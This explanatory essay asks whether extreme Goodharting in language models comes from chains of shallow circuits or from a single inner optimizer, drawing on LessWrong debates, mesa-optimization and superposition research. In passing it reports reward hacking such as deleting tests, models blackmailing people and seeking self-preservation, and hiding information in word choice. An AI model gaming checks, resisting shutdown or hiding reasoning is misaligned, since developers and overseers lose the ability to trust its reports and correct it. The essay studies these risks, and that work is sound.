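# Does extreme Goodharting come from long chains of short circuits or from a single optimizer?

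## Goodhart's law, extreme solutions, circuits and optimizers

Goodhart's law is best known as the claim that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about British monetary policy, remarking that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

Goodhart's law matters for artificial intelligence because developers can rarely write down exactly what they want from a system, so they train it on a stand-in, such as a score, a set of tests, or the ratings of hired reviewers. Researchers who study AI risk have long worried that a capable enough system would push the stand-in to an extreme and wreck whatever it stood for. They disagree about what kind of machinery could do that. One account is that it takes a single process inside the AI that searches through options and ranks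 them all by one objective. A rival account, *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, appeared on 17 March 2026 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of this discussion. It describes a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, as a huge store of short computations, and holds that ruthless optimization could come only from stringing many of them together.

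### Proxies and how they fail

A proxy is a measure that stands in for what people want, and that they select or train a system to raise. Goodharting is raising the proxy in ways that do not raise what it stands for. In an example from the EA Forum, a university promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish, and the researchers start splitting one paper into three.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes Goodhart effects using two functions over the possible states of a system. The true goal, G, is not known well enough for the person in charge to act on, so that person measures a proxy, M. The person keeps only the states in which M exceeds some threshold, and the resulting collapse of the statistical relationship between G and M is a Goodhart effect.

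They distinguish four variants, which Scott Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) illustrates with basketball, where height is a proxy for ability. Regressional Goodhart happens because selecting the highest proxy values also selects the cases where the proxy most overstates the goal, so a random seven-footer will probably play worse than the best player, who is only 6'3". Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches cases so unusual that the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8'11" and needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes one quantity in the hope of changing another that it does not cause, as when a person who wants to be taller takes up basketball. Adversarial Goodhart happens when another party has its own reasons to corrupt the measure, as when an aspiring professional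 lies about height.

The causal variant has a plausible counterpart in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies reward models, which are networks trained to predict how good people would find an answer. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Selecting answers by those scores will then yield longer answers that are no better.

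Of the four variants of Goodhart's law, only the adversarial one requires another agent with aims of its own. Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection, and a toy model of the extremal variant in *Goodhart Taxonomy* contains no mind. In the model, a proxy and a goal are correlated and scattered in a bell-shaped cloud around zero, and nothing outside a large circle is possible. Selection consists of drawing some number of points at random and keeping the one with the highest proxy value. Increasing the number of draws, with nothing else changed, at first improves both quantities because they are correlated. With an enormous number of draws, the selected point lies at the edge of the circle where the proxy is as large as it can be, and the goal has dropped back to about zero, its average.

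So a system's Goodharting, even badly, is poor evidence that anything inside it was aiming at the proxy. Ordinary cases also give little warning of an extremal failure, because it involves a sharp change in behaviour. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, compares regressional Goodhart to interpolating within one's data and extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond them.

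### Weak and strong Goodharting

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the proxy further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, refined this into four outcomes. They examine the expected value of the goal among cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises as far as it can. For the two milder outcomes, they also track the correlation between proxy and goal.

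| Outcome | Correlation of proxy and goal as the proxy rises | Expected value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | goes to its maximum |
| Benign | fades to zero | still goes to its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below its maximum |
| Strong | not part of the definition | falls to its minimum |

In the benign row, the goal and the proxy's error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error does. The proxy then becomes a worse measure of the goal at high levels, but pushing the proxy higher still raises the goal.

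Their strong row requires the goal to fall all the way to its minimum. A looser sense is more useful and fits the worry about AI better. In this sense, beyond some point, more optimization of the proxy makes the true goal worse, whereas under weak Goodharting it only fails to make the goal better. In bad cases the goal ends up lower than if nobody had optimized anything. Overfitting is a familiar example from machine learning. Engineers who want a network to label new photographs correctly train it on a fixed collection of old ones. Performance on both improves for a while, but then performance on the new photographs stalls and often gets worse while the training score keeps rising. Engineers commonly respond by stopping training early. Another example, also from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, is the human taste for sugar. It served people well when sugar was scarce and went along with nutrition, but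 it makes them less healthy now that they can have as much as they like.

Reward hacking is the form of Goodharting that AI developers see most often. It means getting a high score from a grader without doing the intended task. For example, a coding system asked to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Whether a reward hack is weak or strong depends on how it affects the goal. Padding an answer to please a grader wastes the reader's time. Deleting the tests leaves the program's owner worse off than before, because the program still has the same faults and there are no tests to reveal them.

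### Edge instantiation

An extremal failure needs something to push the system to an extreme. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that optimization routinely does this. His LessWrong page *Edge instantiation*, last edited in 2016, defines the problem as the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at an edge of the solution space, where it looks to the designer like a bizarre way of meeting the request or a failure to meet it at all.

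His first example comes from Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the best way to score well on such a goal would be to fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The score depends on the number of smiles, not their size, and smaller faces leave room for more of them, so the highest score comes from the smallest faces physically possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the general point that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push every unconstrained aspect to an extreme value. If that is right, the search leads to the bad outcome systematically, rather than through an unlucky reading of an ambiguous instruction.

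Yudkowsky's second example shows why he thinks capping the score at "good enough" fails to prevent extreme solutions. Someone asks an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, with about four buckets of water in mind. If the score rises with the amount of water, the agent floods the building. So the designer sets the score to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. A flood now scores no higher than a full cauldron. But the agent cannot be certain that any plan will work, and it ranks plans by their chance of success. Pouring four buckets and shutting down might succeed with probability 99.9%. Building helpers that refill the cauldron again and again, in case one breaks or somebody takes water out, might succeed with probability 99.99%. The agent therefore chooses the extreme plan to gain a slightly higher chance of success.

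A designer could go further and build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected score is at least 0.999. Four buckets would pass, but so would the flood, and the acceptance rule doesn't favour the modest plan. The result then depends on the process that proposes plans. If any stage of that process ranks plans by a different criterion (Yudkowsky suggests minimizing the disk space it uses), the extreme plan may rank first at that stage and then pass the final check. A satisficer might also find that building a maximizer is a good enough plan. Prohibitions have a similar problem, since an agent forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms can build other agents that do the moving.

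This is a thought experiment about very capable agents, and the LessWrong page presents it as a hypothesis that applies much less to systems that search a smaller range of options. It depends on some stage of the system ranking a wide range of options and taking the top one. If the lookup-table account of language models is right, they may not contain such a stage.

### Passes, circuits and chains

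A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token comes from a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform, so longer work takes more passes. Chain of thought is text that a model generates and then uses as input while working on a problem. Each new token is added to the input for the next pass, so later passes can use earlier results.

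A participant in the discussion under *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* compared a language model's successive passes to a row of copies of the same person. Each copy hears what the previous one said, thinks for perhaps a second, and repeats it to the next with one word added. Others objected that the comparison omits the internal states computed at earlier positions in the text, which later passes can also use and which carry far more information than a word.

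A circuit is a part of a neural network that carries out one identifiable computation. To find circuits, researchers draw the network as a graph, with its components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another. They then look for a small subgraph that accounts for some behaviour. They test a candidate by disabling it to see whether the behaviour fails, and by checking whether it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. Such work has moved beyond toy networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

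The evidence only partly supports the idea that circuits are tidy, separate modules. Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in seven models. Within a task, the circuits for different examples shared many components, and disabling the shared ones cut accuracy by up to about 100% of its original level. But disabling one task's circuit damaged another task about as much as disabling the other task's own circuit did, so the components were necessary but not specific to a task. Some overlap is expected under superposition, in which a network stores more features or circuits than it has neurons by having them share neurons. A small research field, catalogued on LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup* page, studies whether and how networks compute with information stored this way.

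People in this dispute also use "circuit" for things of very different sizes. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* mostly treats a whole forward pass as one circuit. A critic in the comments expected circuits to be much shorter, with many in series inside each pass and the output of each determining which one runs next. Chaining means running circuits in sequence so that the output of one selects or feeds the next. If a whole pass is one circuit, chaining begins only when the model writes a second token, whereas if circuits are shorter, a good deal of chaining has already happened before the first token appears.

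### Bits of optimization

To say that one mechanism can optimize harder than another, one needs a unit. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes by preference, find the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome achieved, and take the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction:

bits = log₂(1 / chance of an outcome at least this good)

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), achieving the second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits of optimisation, because it is in the top quarter. Achieving the best of 1,024 equally likely options counts as 10 bits, and each doubling of the number of options adds one bit.

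The number of bits depends on what would have happened by default. As one commenter on the 2023 post remarked, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same taco represents different amounts of optimization. The number also depends on how outcomes are ranked, so ten bits on the proxy may be zero bits, or worse, on the goal.

The count also doesn't show when the optimization took place. Direct optimization means searching for an answer when it is needed, while amortized optimization means recalling what earlier training found to work. A chess computer that examines millions of positions before each move optimizes directly, while a player who recognises the position and plays the usual reply is using what they learned years ago. If training has found a trick that would succeed once in 1,024 random attempts, a model that recalls the trick gets its 10 bits without any search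 when it answers.

### Optimizers inside a trained model

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the single-optimizer account its standard vocabulary. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Because this definition depends on internal structure, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle very reliably. The cap does no searching, and the optimizer was the person who designed it.

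Training is itself an optimizer under this definition, since it searches through possible settings of a network for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. The network that training finds may also run a search of its own, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta"). The objective of that inner search need not match the one used in training. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced brains that pursue other things, so that some people decide not to have children. They use "mesa-optimizer" for the whole network, not for a little agent inside it.

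This definition is narrower than some. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of optimization, applies "optimizing system" to anything whose states move up some ordering over time, even without a search or an explicit objective. By that standard, a long run of circuits could optimize without containing an optimizer in the 2019 sense. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

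### Three separate questions

A single optimizer here means one internal process that searches over options and ranks them all by the same objective. The dispute consists of three questions that people often argue about as if they were one.

A single short circuit would Goodhart strongly only if it reached outcomes that score high on the proxy and would be rare by chance, and if performance on the goal got worse as the proxy score rose. A circuit that misfires on an unfamiliar input does not meet these conditions, however harmful the result. Since a short circuit has few steps in which to compare alternatives, most of the bits of optimization needed to reach such outcomes would presumably have to come from training.

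Chaining is unnecessary for strong Goodharting if a single short circuit can produce it. Even if no short circuit can, chaining might still be unnecessary, because the optimization pressure can come from outside the model. For example, someone who collects 1,024 outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score has applied 10 bits of selection, regardless of what produced each output.

The critic who expected short circuits in series thought that such a structure "can be very agentic, when large enough". Whether chaining is sufficient without a single optimizer depends partly on what counts as one. A model could list ten plans in its chain of thought, compare each with a written goal and pick the best. No one circuit would do the searching, but the chain as a whole would search and rank by one objective, so it would be a single optimizer spread over thousands of passes. The question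 is harder for a chain with no shared ranking, in which each circuit responds only to the previous one's output. Such a chain could drive a proxy to a ruinous extreme only if the circuits' small effects added up in one direction instead of cancelling out or wandering.

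## The argument that models are stores of short circuits

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* starts by observing that, by early 2026, language models could do long and difficult work when given a scratchpad for their reasoning and access to other software. If someone had described such systems in 2019, the author would have expected almost uncontrollable optimizers that pursued their goals tirelessly and found edge instantiations in everything. The models did not seem to behave that way. They did hack rewards, but developers had reduced this to a level that customers would accept. The author describes the models' behaviour as capable but "without apparent agent structure".

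The author thinks the most fitting reply is "Just you wait". On that view, the models were capable but far from the superhuman systems in the original arguments, so the trouble either had not arrived or was already there but hidden by deceptive models. The post offers another explanation, which is that a model might be capable because it contains an enormous number of short procedures that work, without an internal process that searches for the best thing to do.

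A giant lookup table is an imaginary machine that behaves intelligently because it stores a response to every possible input. Nobody could build one for language. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ inputs of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The table becomes much smaller if its entries are short circuits instead of finished answers, because one circuit for adding numbers can handle a vast range of inputs.

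Lookup tables were already a problem for theorists who wanted to infer from a system's behaviour that it was built like an agent. Some excluded such tables by assumption. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant required only that an optimizer appear somewhere in the table's history. For a language model, that optimizer would be the training process.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The 2024 post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* quotes a similar view that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expressed around 2020. Shah thought that systems trained by reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward) looked like a "grab bag of heuristics" that correlated well with getting reward. Shah expected the heuristics to become more general as systems became more powerful, but thought they would still not divide naturally into an objective, a model of the world and a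 search.

A commenter under *Inner Misalignment in "Simulator" LLMs* guessed that a language model is a fuzzy lookup table over a vast number of mostly shallow patterns in text, based on findings that deep networks behave like huge ensembles of fairly shallow paths. Each stored pattern would match the input to some degree, and the patterns that match well would add their predictions to the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Many patterns would have to work side by side in every layer. If each one first produced its result in its own internal code, the network would need to repeat the machinery for translating that code into words many times per layer, which would be very wasteful.

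The commenter agreed that this architecture looks badly suited to general-purpose search, meaning search that can be applied to any problem. Since nobody had found a much better architecture in over five years of trying, the commenter concluded that such search probably matters less for powerful thinking than people had assumed. The other participant accepted this description of current models but argued that if language models cannot support that kind of search, they probably cannot reach human-level generality. In this participant's view, whatever architecture replaces them will support search and bring back the danger of a misaligned inner optimizer.

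The 2024 post takes the idea furthest. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from the training data, such as a rule that raises the "dog" signal when dog ears and a dog snout are both present. The hypothesis is that a bag of such heuristics is a useful model of everything a network computes, and that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond. Under this hypothesis, any searching or planning that language models do is itself made of heuristics, so a model can be a bag of heuristics and still contain an optimizer.

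That post admits that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable. With no limit on the number of heuristics, one can break down almost anything into them, so the hypothesis fits every prediction about how future systems will behave. The post describes a narrower claim, that people will be able to understand the pieces, as easier to test. Even then, the evidence will be skewed because researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complicated structures.

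The lookup-table post adds to earlier work only to the extent that it limits what a model's collection of circuits can be like. It makes claims about how long a circuit can be, how circuits combine, how the model selects one, and how many there are.

### Short circuits that fit together

In the author's model, circuits are limited in depth, since each is usually one forward pass, and they are stored in superposition. Their number grows faster than the width of the network (the number of neurons in a layer), so doubling the width more than doubles the number of circuits. They also correct errors, which they would need to do if they share neurons and disturb one another.

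Circuits are also composable, meaning that each takes the same type of input as the others produce. The author was thinking mainly of the text that passes from one forward pass to the next. A circuit that can only read computer code is of little use after one that writes medieval Latin. The author thinks reinforcement learning selects circuits for composability, especially when it uses verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides whether an answer is right. This might also explain some of the sameness of AI prose, since a model that keeps to one format spends fewer steps translating between formats.

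One commenter predicted that base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training, would also have composable circuits. The author replied with informal observations. The base version of DeepSeek-v3.1 usually switched genres about every 20 tokens, mixing English with Chinese characters, code and Cyrillic. A base version of Llama 3 drifted more slowly but still tended to change genre after about 100 tokens, as if one document had ended and an unrelated one had begun. Models with further training did this much less. The commenter answered that base models are trained to produce whatever internet text contains, and still expected their circuits to compose well on familiar material. The observations fit the author's claim, but they concern the style of the output and don't show whether two circuits inside the model can use each other's results.

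Another commenter compared training with evolution to suggest why training might produce short, specialised circuits. Evolution makes random changes and keeps those that help over a whole lifetime, so the benefits of an adaptation that is useful in many situations add up. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, calculates how each weight (an adjustable number in the network) should change to improve performance on individual examples, and averages the results. It would therefore tend to miss changes that help only slightly on any one example but whose benefits accumulate across many, and to settle on local structure. Someone else objected that evolution also mostly produces narrow intelligences, with humans as an outlier. The commenter who made the comparison offered it as an unpolished theory, and nobody in the exchange tested it.

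### How the model picks a circuit

A large store of circuits needs a way to select the right one. The author infers that another algorithm does this, and that it must take very few sequential steps. It would rely on features of the problem that the network can compute in parallel, such as topic, format and kind of question.

If the selector could predict what each circuit would lead to and compare the results, it would be a single optimizer with a large library of circuits. A selector that matches surface features is more like a person who sees a screw and reaches for a screwdriver.

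The author supports the inference with two observations about behaviour. Language models faced with a hard problem often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to devise a complicated new one. And when models have blackmailed people, tried to preserve themselves or hacked rewards, their actions looked opportunistic, and they did not carefully hide what they had done or make it part of a larger plan. Both observations are impressions from early 2026, and a real search might look much the same from outside if it were poor or short.

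There is some evidence that simple signals inside a model can switch on complex circuits. A participant in the discussion of *Rotations in Superposition* pointed to work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found that models have features for whether they recognise a person or thing, and that these features control whether the model looks up facts about it. In the small version of GPT-2, an early language model, a single neuron in the first layer does the recognising. The lookup it controls is presumably very complex, since a team at Google DeepMind could not reverse-engineer it. The lookup-table account depends on this kind of arrangement, but recognising a name is an easy case, and picking a strategy for an unfamiliar engineering problem may take more than a few parallel checks.

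### Aligning circuits one at a time

The author's most optimistic claim is a guess that ordinary safety training aligns most or almost all circuits individually, "insofar such a shallow program can be misaligned at all". For this training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model, or Constitutional AI, in which a model's answers are judged against a written set of principles.

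If models are stores of short circuits, then a folk picture of alignment is mostly correct: a model contains good parts and bad parts, and developers make it safe by deleting the bad ones or turning them down. The model would have a large but finite number of circuits, and gradient descent could strengthen, weaken or remove each of them. The author's "extremely speculative guess" is that a model with a trillion parameters (the weights and other numbers set during training) stores fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that sufficiently thorough safety training could check all or nearly all of them. Alignment would then depend only on how much computing power developers were willing to use. They might use too little, but that would be a smaller problem than a model that worked against them.

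Some readers did not see what it would mean to align a circuit. One asked how a circuit that adds numbers or recalls a fact could follow or violate a developer's rules. If most circuits are like that, calling them individually aligned is true but uninformative, because the harm would come from how the model uses them. Another reader imagined each circuit as a single logic gate. Gates can be combined into any program, so a model built from short circuits could in principle behave in almost any way. This reader expected training on the pieces to secure good behaviour only in situations resembling the training data. The author's argument therefore requires circuits that are large enough to behave well or badly on their own and that still behave well when combined.

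It also needs the number of circuits to be manageable.

### How many circuits fit in a network

A quadrillion circuits in a trillion parameters would be a thousand circuits per parameter. One commenter told the author, "You are wildly overestimating how much computation in superposition is possible." The commenter argued that the bottleneck is fitting the circuits into the weights, not fitting information into the neurons.

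The difference between storing features and computing with them explains why. A layer's activity at a given moment is a list of numbers, one per neuron, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A network can store each feature as a direction in that space. If a little interference between features is acceptable, the directions only need to be nearly at right angles to one another, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But to compute with a feature, the network also needs weights that read it, transform it and write out the result, and the number of weights grows much more slowly.

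*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), which the lookup-table post cites, gives one of the main constructions. For a toy task on m features, a one-layer network needs only about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a million features would take about 10,000 neurons. The paper then adds layers that correct errors, so that a deep network of width d can imitate a circuit of width about d^1.5. The post's author means this kind of growth, which is far slower than exponential, when describing a store that grows faster than the network's width.

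Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits in the other direction. For a broad class of problems, including logical operations on pairs of features, computing m features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. Part of the proof rests on a counting argument, which *A Lay Introduction to "On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition"* explains. A network with too few parameters cannot represent enough different things, though this was hard to prove rigorously for noisy computation. Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to these limits. So the number of features can grow roughly as the square of the number of neurons, but no faster than the number of parameters. If one ignores an unspecified constant factor, a trillion parameters could compute something like 30 billion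 such features.

These results concern individual features. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) study whole circuits in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. They embed T small networks, each with d neurons per layer, in one large network with D neurons per layer and the same number of layers. There are too many small networks to give each its own neurons, so they copy each small neuron onto several large ones and arrange the copies so that neurons from two different circuits share at most one large neuron. Only z of the circuits may be active on any forward pass, and z must be small.

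The main difficulty is noise, because an active circuit leaks a little of its signal into inactive circuits that share its neurons. In the next layer, the leaked signal flows back into the active circuits as an error. Inactive circuits' weights remain in the network, so the error grows with the total number of stored circuits and not just the number in use. The largest errors first appear in the second layer, so an experiment on a one-layer network would miss them. *Circuits in Superposition* calculated this error incorrectly for an earlier version of the construction, and that version's errors grew too large over several layers. The corrected version works only if inactive circuits do not respond to small disturbances, which stops most of the noise from spreading.

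The largest number of circuits that fits, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, is then

T ≈ D² / (z² d²)

This formula keeps the error small in every circuit on every input. If only the average error had to be small, the formula would divide by z instead of z². In either case, the small networks together cannot have more parameters than the large one.

Suppose the large network is 10,000 neurons wide and each circuit is 10 wide. If each circuit had its own neurons, the network could hold 1,000 circuits. The parameters would allow at most a million. If ten circuits are active at once, the formula gives about 10,000. Doubling the width of the large network would quadruple that number. By contrast, the number of features the network could merely store grows exponentially with its width.

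*Block Structured Computation in Superposition* reaches a similar figure by a different method. It fits D²/d² circuits of width d into a network slightly wider than D and two layers deeper than the circuits. Counting parameters gives an upper limit not much higher than that, about a third higher for circuits 10 neurons wide and 10 layers deep, so a cleverer design of this kind could not gain much.

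A circuit 10 neurons wide that runs through 100 layers has about 10,000 parameters, so under these limits a trillion-parameter network could hold at most 100 million such circuits, ten million times fewer than the author's guess of a quadrillion. Noise would lower the number further. Someone who tested a construction of this kind on small networks reported that it worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004, or 0.4% of what the parameters alone would allow. At that rate, superposition stores more circuits than separate neurons would only if the network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit.

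The author guessed only that there are fewer than a quadrillion circuits, so a much lower number is consistent with that guess. It also makes checking every circuit more plausible. At a million checks per second, a quadrillion circuits would take about 32 years and 100 million would take less than two minutes. But most of the work would be identifying the circuits, which nobody has listed for a large model, then finding inputs that activate each one and deciding whether what it does is bad.

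A lower number also makes it harder to explain why the models are so capable. The author concedes in a footnote that polynomial growth makes the picture more feasible but less likely to be true. The number of possible sequences of events and actions in the world grows exponentially, and it is unclear whether a polynomial number of circuits would be enough to handle them. The natural answer is that the model combines circuits, so a modest number can handle a huge variety of situations. But the more a model's capability depends on these combinations, the less developers learn by checking circuits one at a time.

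The capacity limits apply to independent circuits, so they don't rule out a larger number of circuits that share parts. A network has astronomically more paths than parameters, just as a small road network offers an enormous number of routes. But training can't delete circuits that share parts as if they were separate items, as the overlapping circuits in Li and Subramani's experiments illustrate. A model therefore has far fewer than a quadrillion circuits that are independent enough to align one by one, and if it has anywhere near a quadrillion in total, they must overlap so much that changing one would change many others.

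These constructions show what a network could contain, not what training produces. *Circuits in Superposition* warns that the structures real networks learn depend heavily on the biases of training. It expects its construction, which is for a simple type of network, to extend easily to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but it does not work out the error bounds for one of a transformer's main components. The constructions also run their circuits side by side instead of letting one circuit use another's results within a pass. That fits the author's picture better than the critic's picture of many short circuits in series.

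A small trained network that once looked like an example of computation in superposition probably isn't one. It seemed to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and did better than expected of a network that computed only 50 of them. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the advantage to an accident in the set-up, which mixed the inputs together in the network's training targets. Without the mixing, the advantage vanished. Memorised facts may be a better place to look for computation in superposition. To recall something about Michael Jordan and not Michael Phelps, a model has to detect a particular combination of names, and it can probably detect far more such combinations than it has neurons.

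### Where the optimization would have to come from

The author expects edge instantiation and Goodhart's law to show up less strongly in a model built from short circuits because of where its optimization takes place. The obvious places for such a model to optimize while running are in selecting a circuit and in chaining the outputs of many circuits.

Selection should be fairly mild if the selector is as shallow as the author thinks. Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling agent could choose any plan, including ones nobody had tried, whereas a shallow selector can choose only from procedures stored during training, based on how well they match the problem's surface features. The model would need to have already stored a plan to build an army of water-carrying helpers, or put one together over many steps.

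Most of the optimization would then be amortized, meaning it took place during training. The author wonders whether the training process uses up all the optimization power, and whether the dangerous thing is the model during training or the training process as a whole. This moves the problem to training but doesn't remove it, because training also ranks by a proxy and can store any extreme trick that scored well for the model to recall later. So the argument that short circuits are mild depends on training having rewarded mostly mild behaviour, as well as on the circuits being short.

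The post's most confident claim is that a single short circuit is unlikely to Goodhart strongly. The post also implies that a running model needs chaining to become a ruthless optimizer, because neither one circuit nor a shallow selector could make it one. This is narrower than claiming that chaining is necessary for strong Goodharting, which pressure from outside the model could also produce. The post does not say whether chaining is sufficient.

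The main reason to doubt the argument is chain of thought. The author calls it the obvious wrinkle in the story, since long chains allow vastly more sequential computation, and had not worked out how they affect the overall picture "besides 'it makes it worse'". The author allows that the whole argument may be moot because long chains of thought let a model string together enough circuits to get the capabilities anyway. The author is almost evenly split on the question a reader would most want the argument to settle, giving 55% to "LLMs are agents" and 45% to "LLMs are stochastic parrots", a phrase for systems that only recombine text they have seen. The author's account of training adds to the worry, because if reinforcement learning selects circuits that work well together, then the training that makes models more useful also makes them better at forming long chains.

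Several readers accepted the description of the model but rejected the author's conclusions. One said that people also rely mostly on shallow heuristics and have a small short-term memory, yet still pursue goals. Another thought the human brain works in roughly the same way: rather crude mechanisms produce each thought, and together the thoughts achieve impressive things. The author agreed that the conclusions were much more speculative than the model, but suggested that people might use some general-purpose search when they act as agents, instead of picking heuristics half at random. The first reader answered that language models do this too, to the extent that they are agents at all. If that is right, chains of short circuits can carry out the general-purpose search that the lookup-table account tries to do without.

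## The case for a single optimizer

The case for a single optimizer starts from the fact that stored short circuits help only in situations they fit. If an AI pursued a goal ruthlessly in circumstances its training never covered, something would have to work out what to do on the spot, and a search that ranks options by one objective would do that. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described when training would be likely to produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that runs such a search. They relied on theory instead of experiments because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

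### When training favours an inner search

Hubinger and colleagues reason that guaranteeing a given level of performance requires a minimum number of bits of optimization. Training can supply them in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can supply some of them while running. They expected tuned heuristics to supply most of the bits, because developers in 2019 usually used far more computing power to train a network than to run it. The best programs for chess, Go and shogi were exceptions because they combined learned heuristics with a tree search, a hand-written procedure that looks ahead through possible moves and replies.

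Searching pays more as tasks become more varied. Suppose a system will face N situations, each of which calls for completely different behaviour, and training has P bits of optimization to spend. Building a search that contributes x bits to each decision costs f(x) of those bits. The rest goes into tuning, which has to cover all N situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. It follows that adding one more bit of search is worthwhile whenever it costs training fewer than N bits. Say it costs 1,000. With ten situations, spending the 1,000 bits on tuning would give each situation 100 bits, so tuning is far better. With a million situations, tuning would give each one only a thousandth of a bit, so search is far better.

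Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The lookup-table account contradicts one of them, the assumption that every situation needs its own separate behaviour. If many situations share a circuit, training only has to produce it once, so stored heuristics can still require little training even when situations vary widely.

A search procedure can also take up less space than a long list of responses. For example, a general procedure for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn through one huge maze. Training with a strong enough bias towards simplicity might therefore produce a general maze solver, even if the training used only one maze. The limited space for circuits in a network also favours search, but a model can save space by combining stored circuits too, so compression does not favour search alone.

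Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that predicting people could lead to search. People often act as optimizers, and a system that can reason about how they optimize could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. This argument applies fairly strongly to language models, because people wrote most of the text they learn to predict.

Other features of training make a mesa-optimizer less likely. Gradient descent improves a network through small changes, so it can reach a search procedure only if each partial version performs better than the last. A search may not help until much of it is in place. A penalty on computing time also favours stored heuristics, because it rewards working out answers during training and saving them. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that a circuit of logic gates cannot be a mesa-optimizer if it solves a problem with the fewest possible gates or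 layers.

A forward pass has a fixed depth, which limits its computation time and so makes heuristics more likely. Saving intermediate results relaxes that limit, as chain of thought does for a language model. By the same reasoning, search is more likely across many passes than inside one.

An inner search matters for Goodharting because it can keep working after its objective stops matching what the developers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for red things instead of doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that searches for routes to red things would head efficiently for the wrong target, whereas an agent with only habits might get lost.

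### Searching afresh or recalling what worked

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) takes the distinction between direct and amortized optimization from Bayesian statistics. Amortized optimization uses a lot of compute to collect good solutions and learn from them, but very little to produce each later answer. Most modern machine learning works this way.

Direct and amortized optimization would give different results even with unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized optimizer would form the best possible estimate of what the solutions in its training data look like. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 on how to align AI. Today's internet contains no such book, so a perfect model of it would produce what people now would write if they were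 guessing at the book's contents.

This difference affects safety. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour, while Millidge expects an amortized one to stay close to it. He thinks extra computing power should make an amortized optimizer safer if its data make harmful behaviour unlikely. The main danger would then be a mistaken generalization.

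That reassurance is weaker for models trained by reinforcement learning, because they may have learned tricks that exploited the proxy during training. An amortized optimizer would repeat such tricks but would not search for more extreme ones.

Millidge doubted that a powerful direct optimizer could easily form within a single forward pass, which cannot branch and loop as a tree search does. He treated search across several passes as a separate possibility, and considered that a model might hide extra information for later passes in its choice of words.

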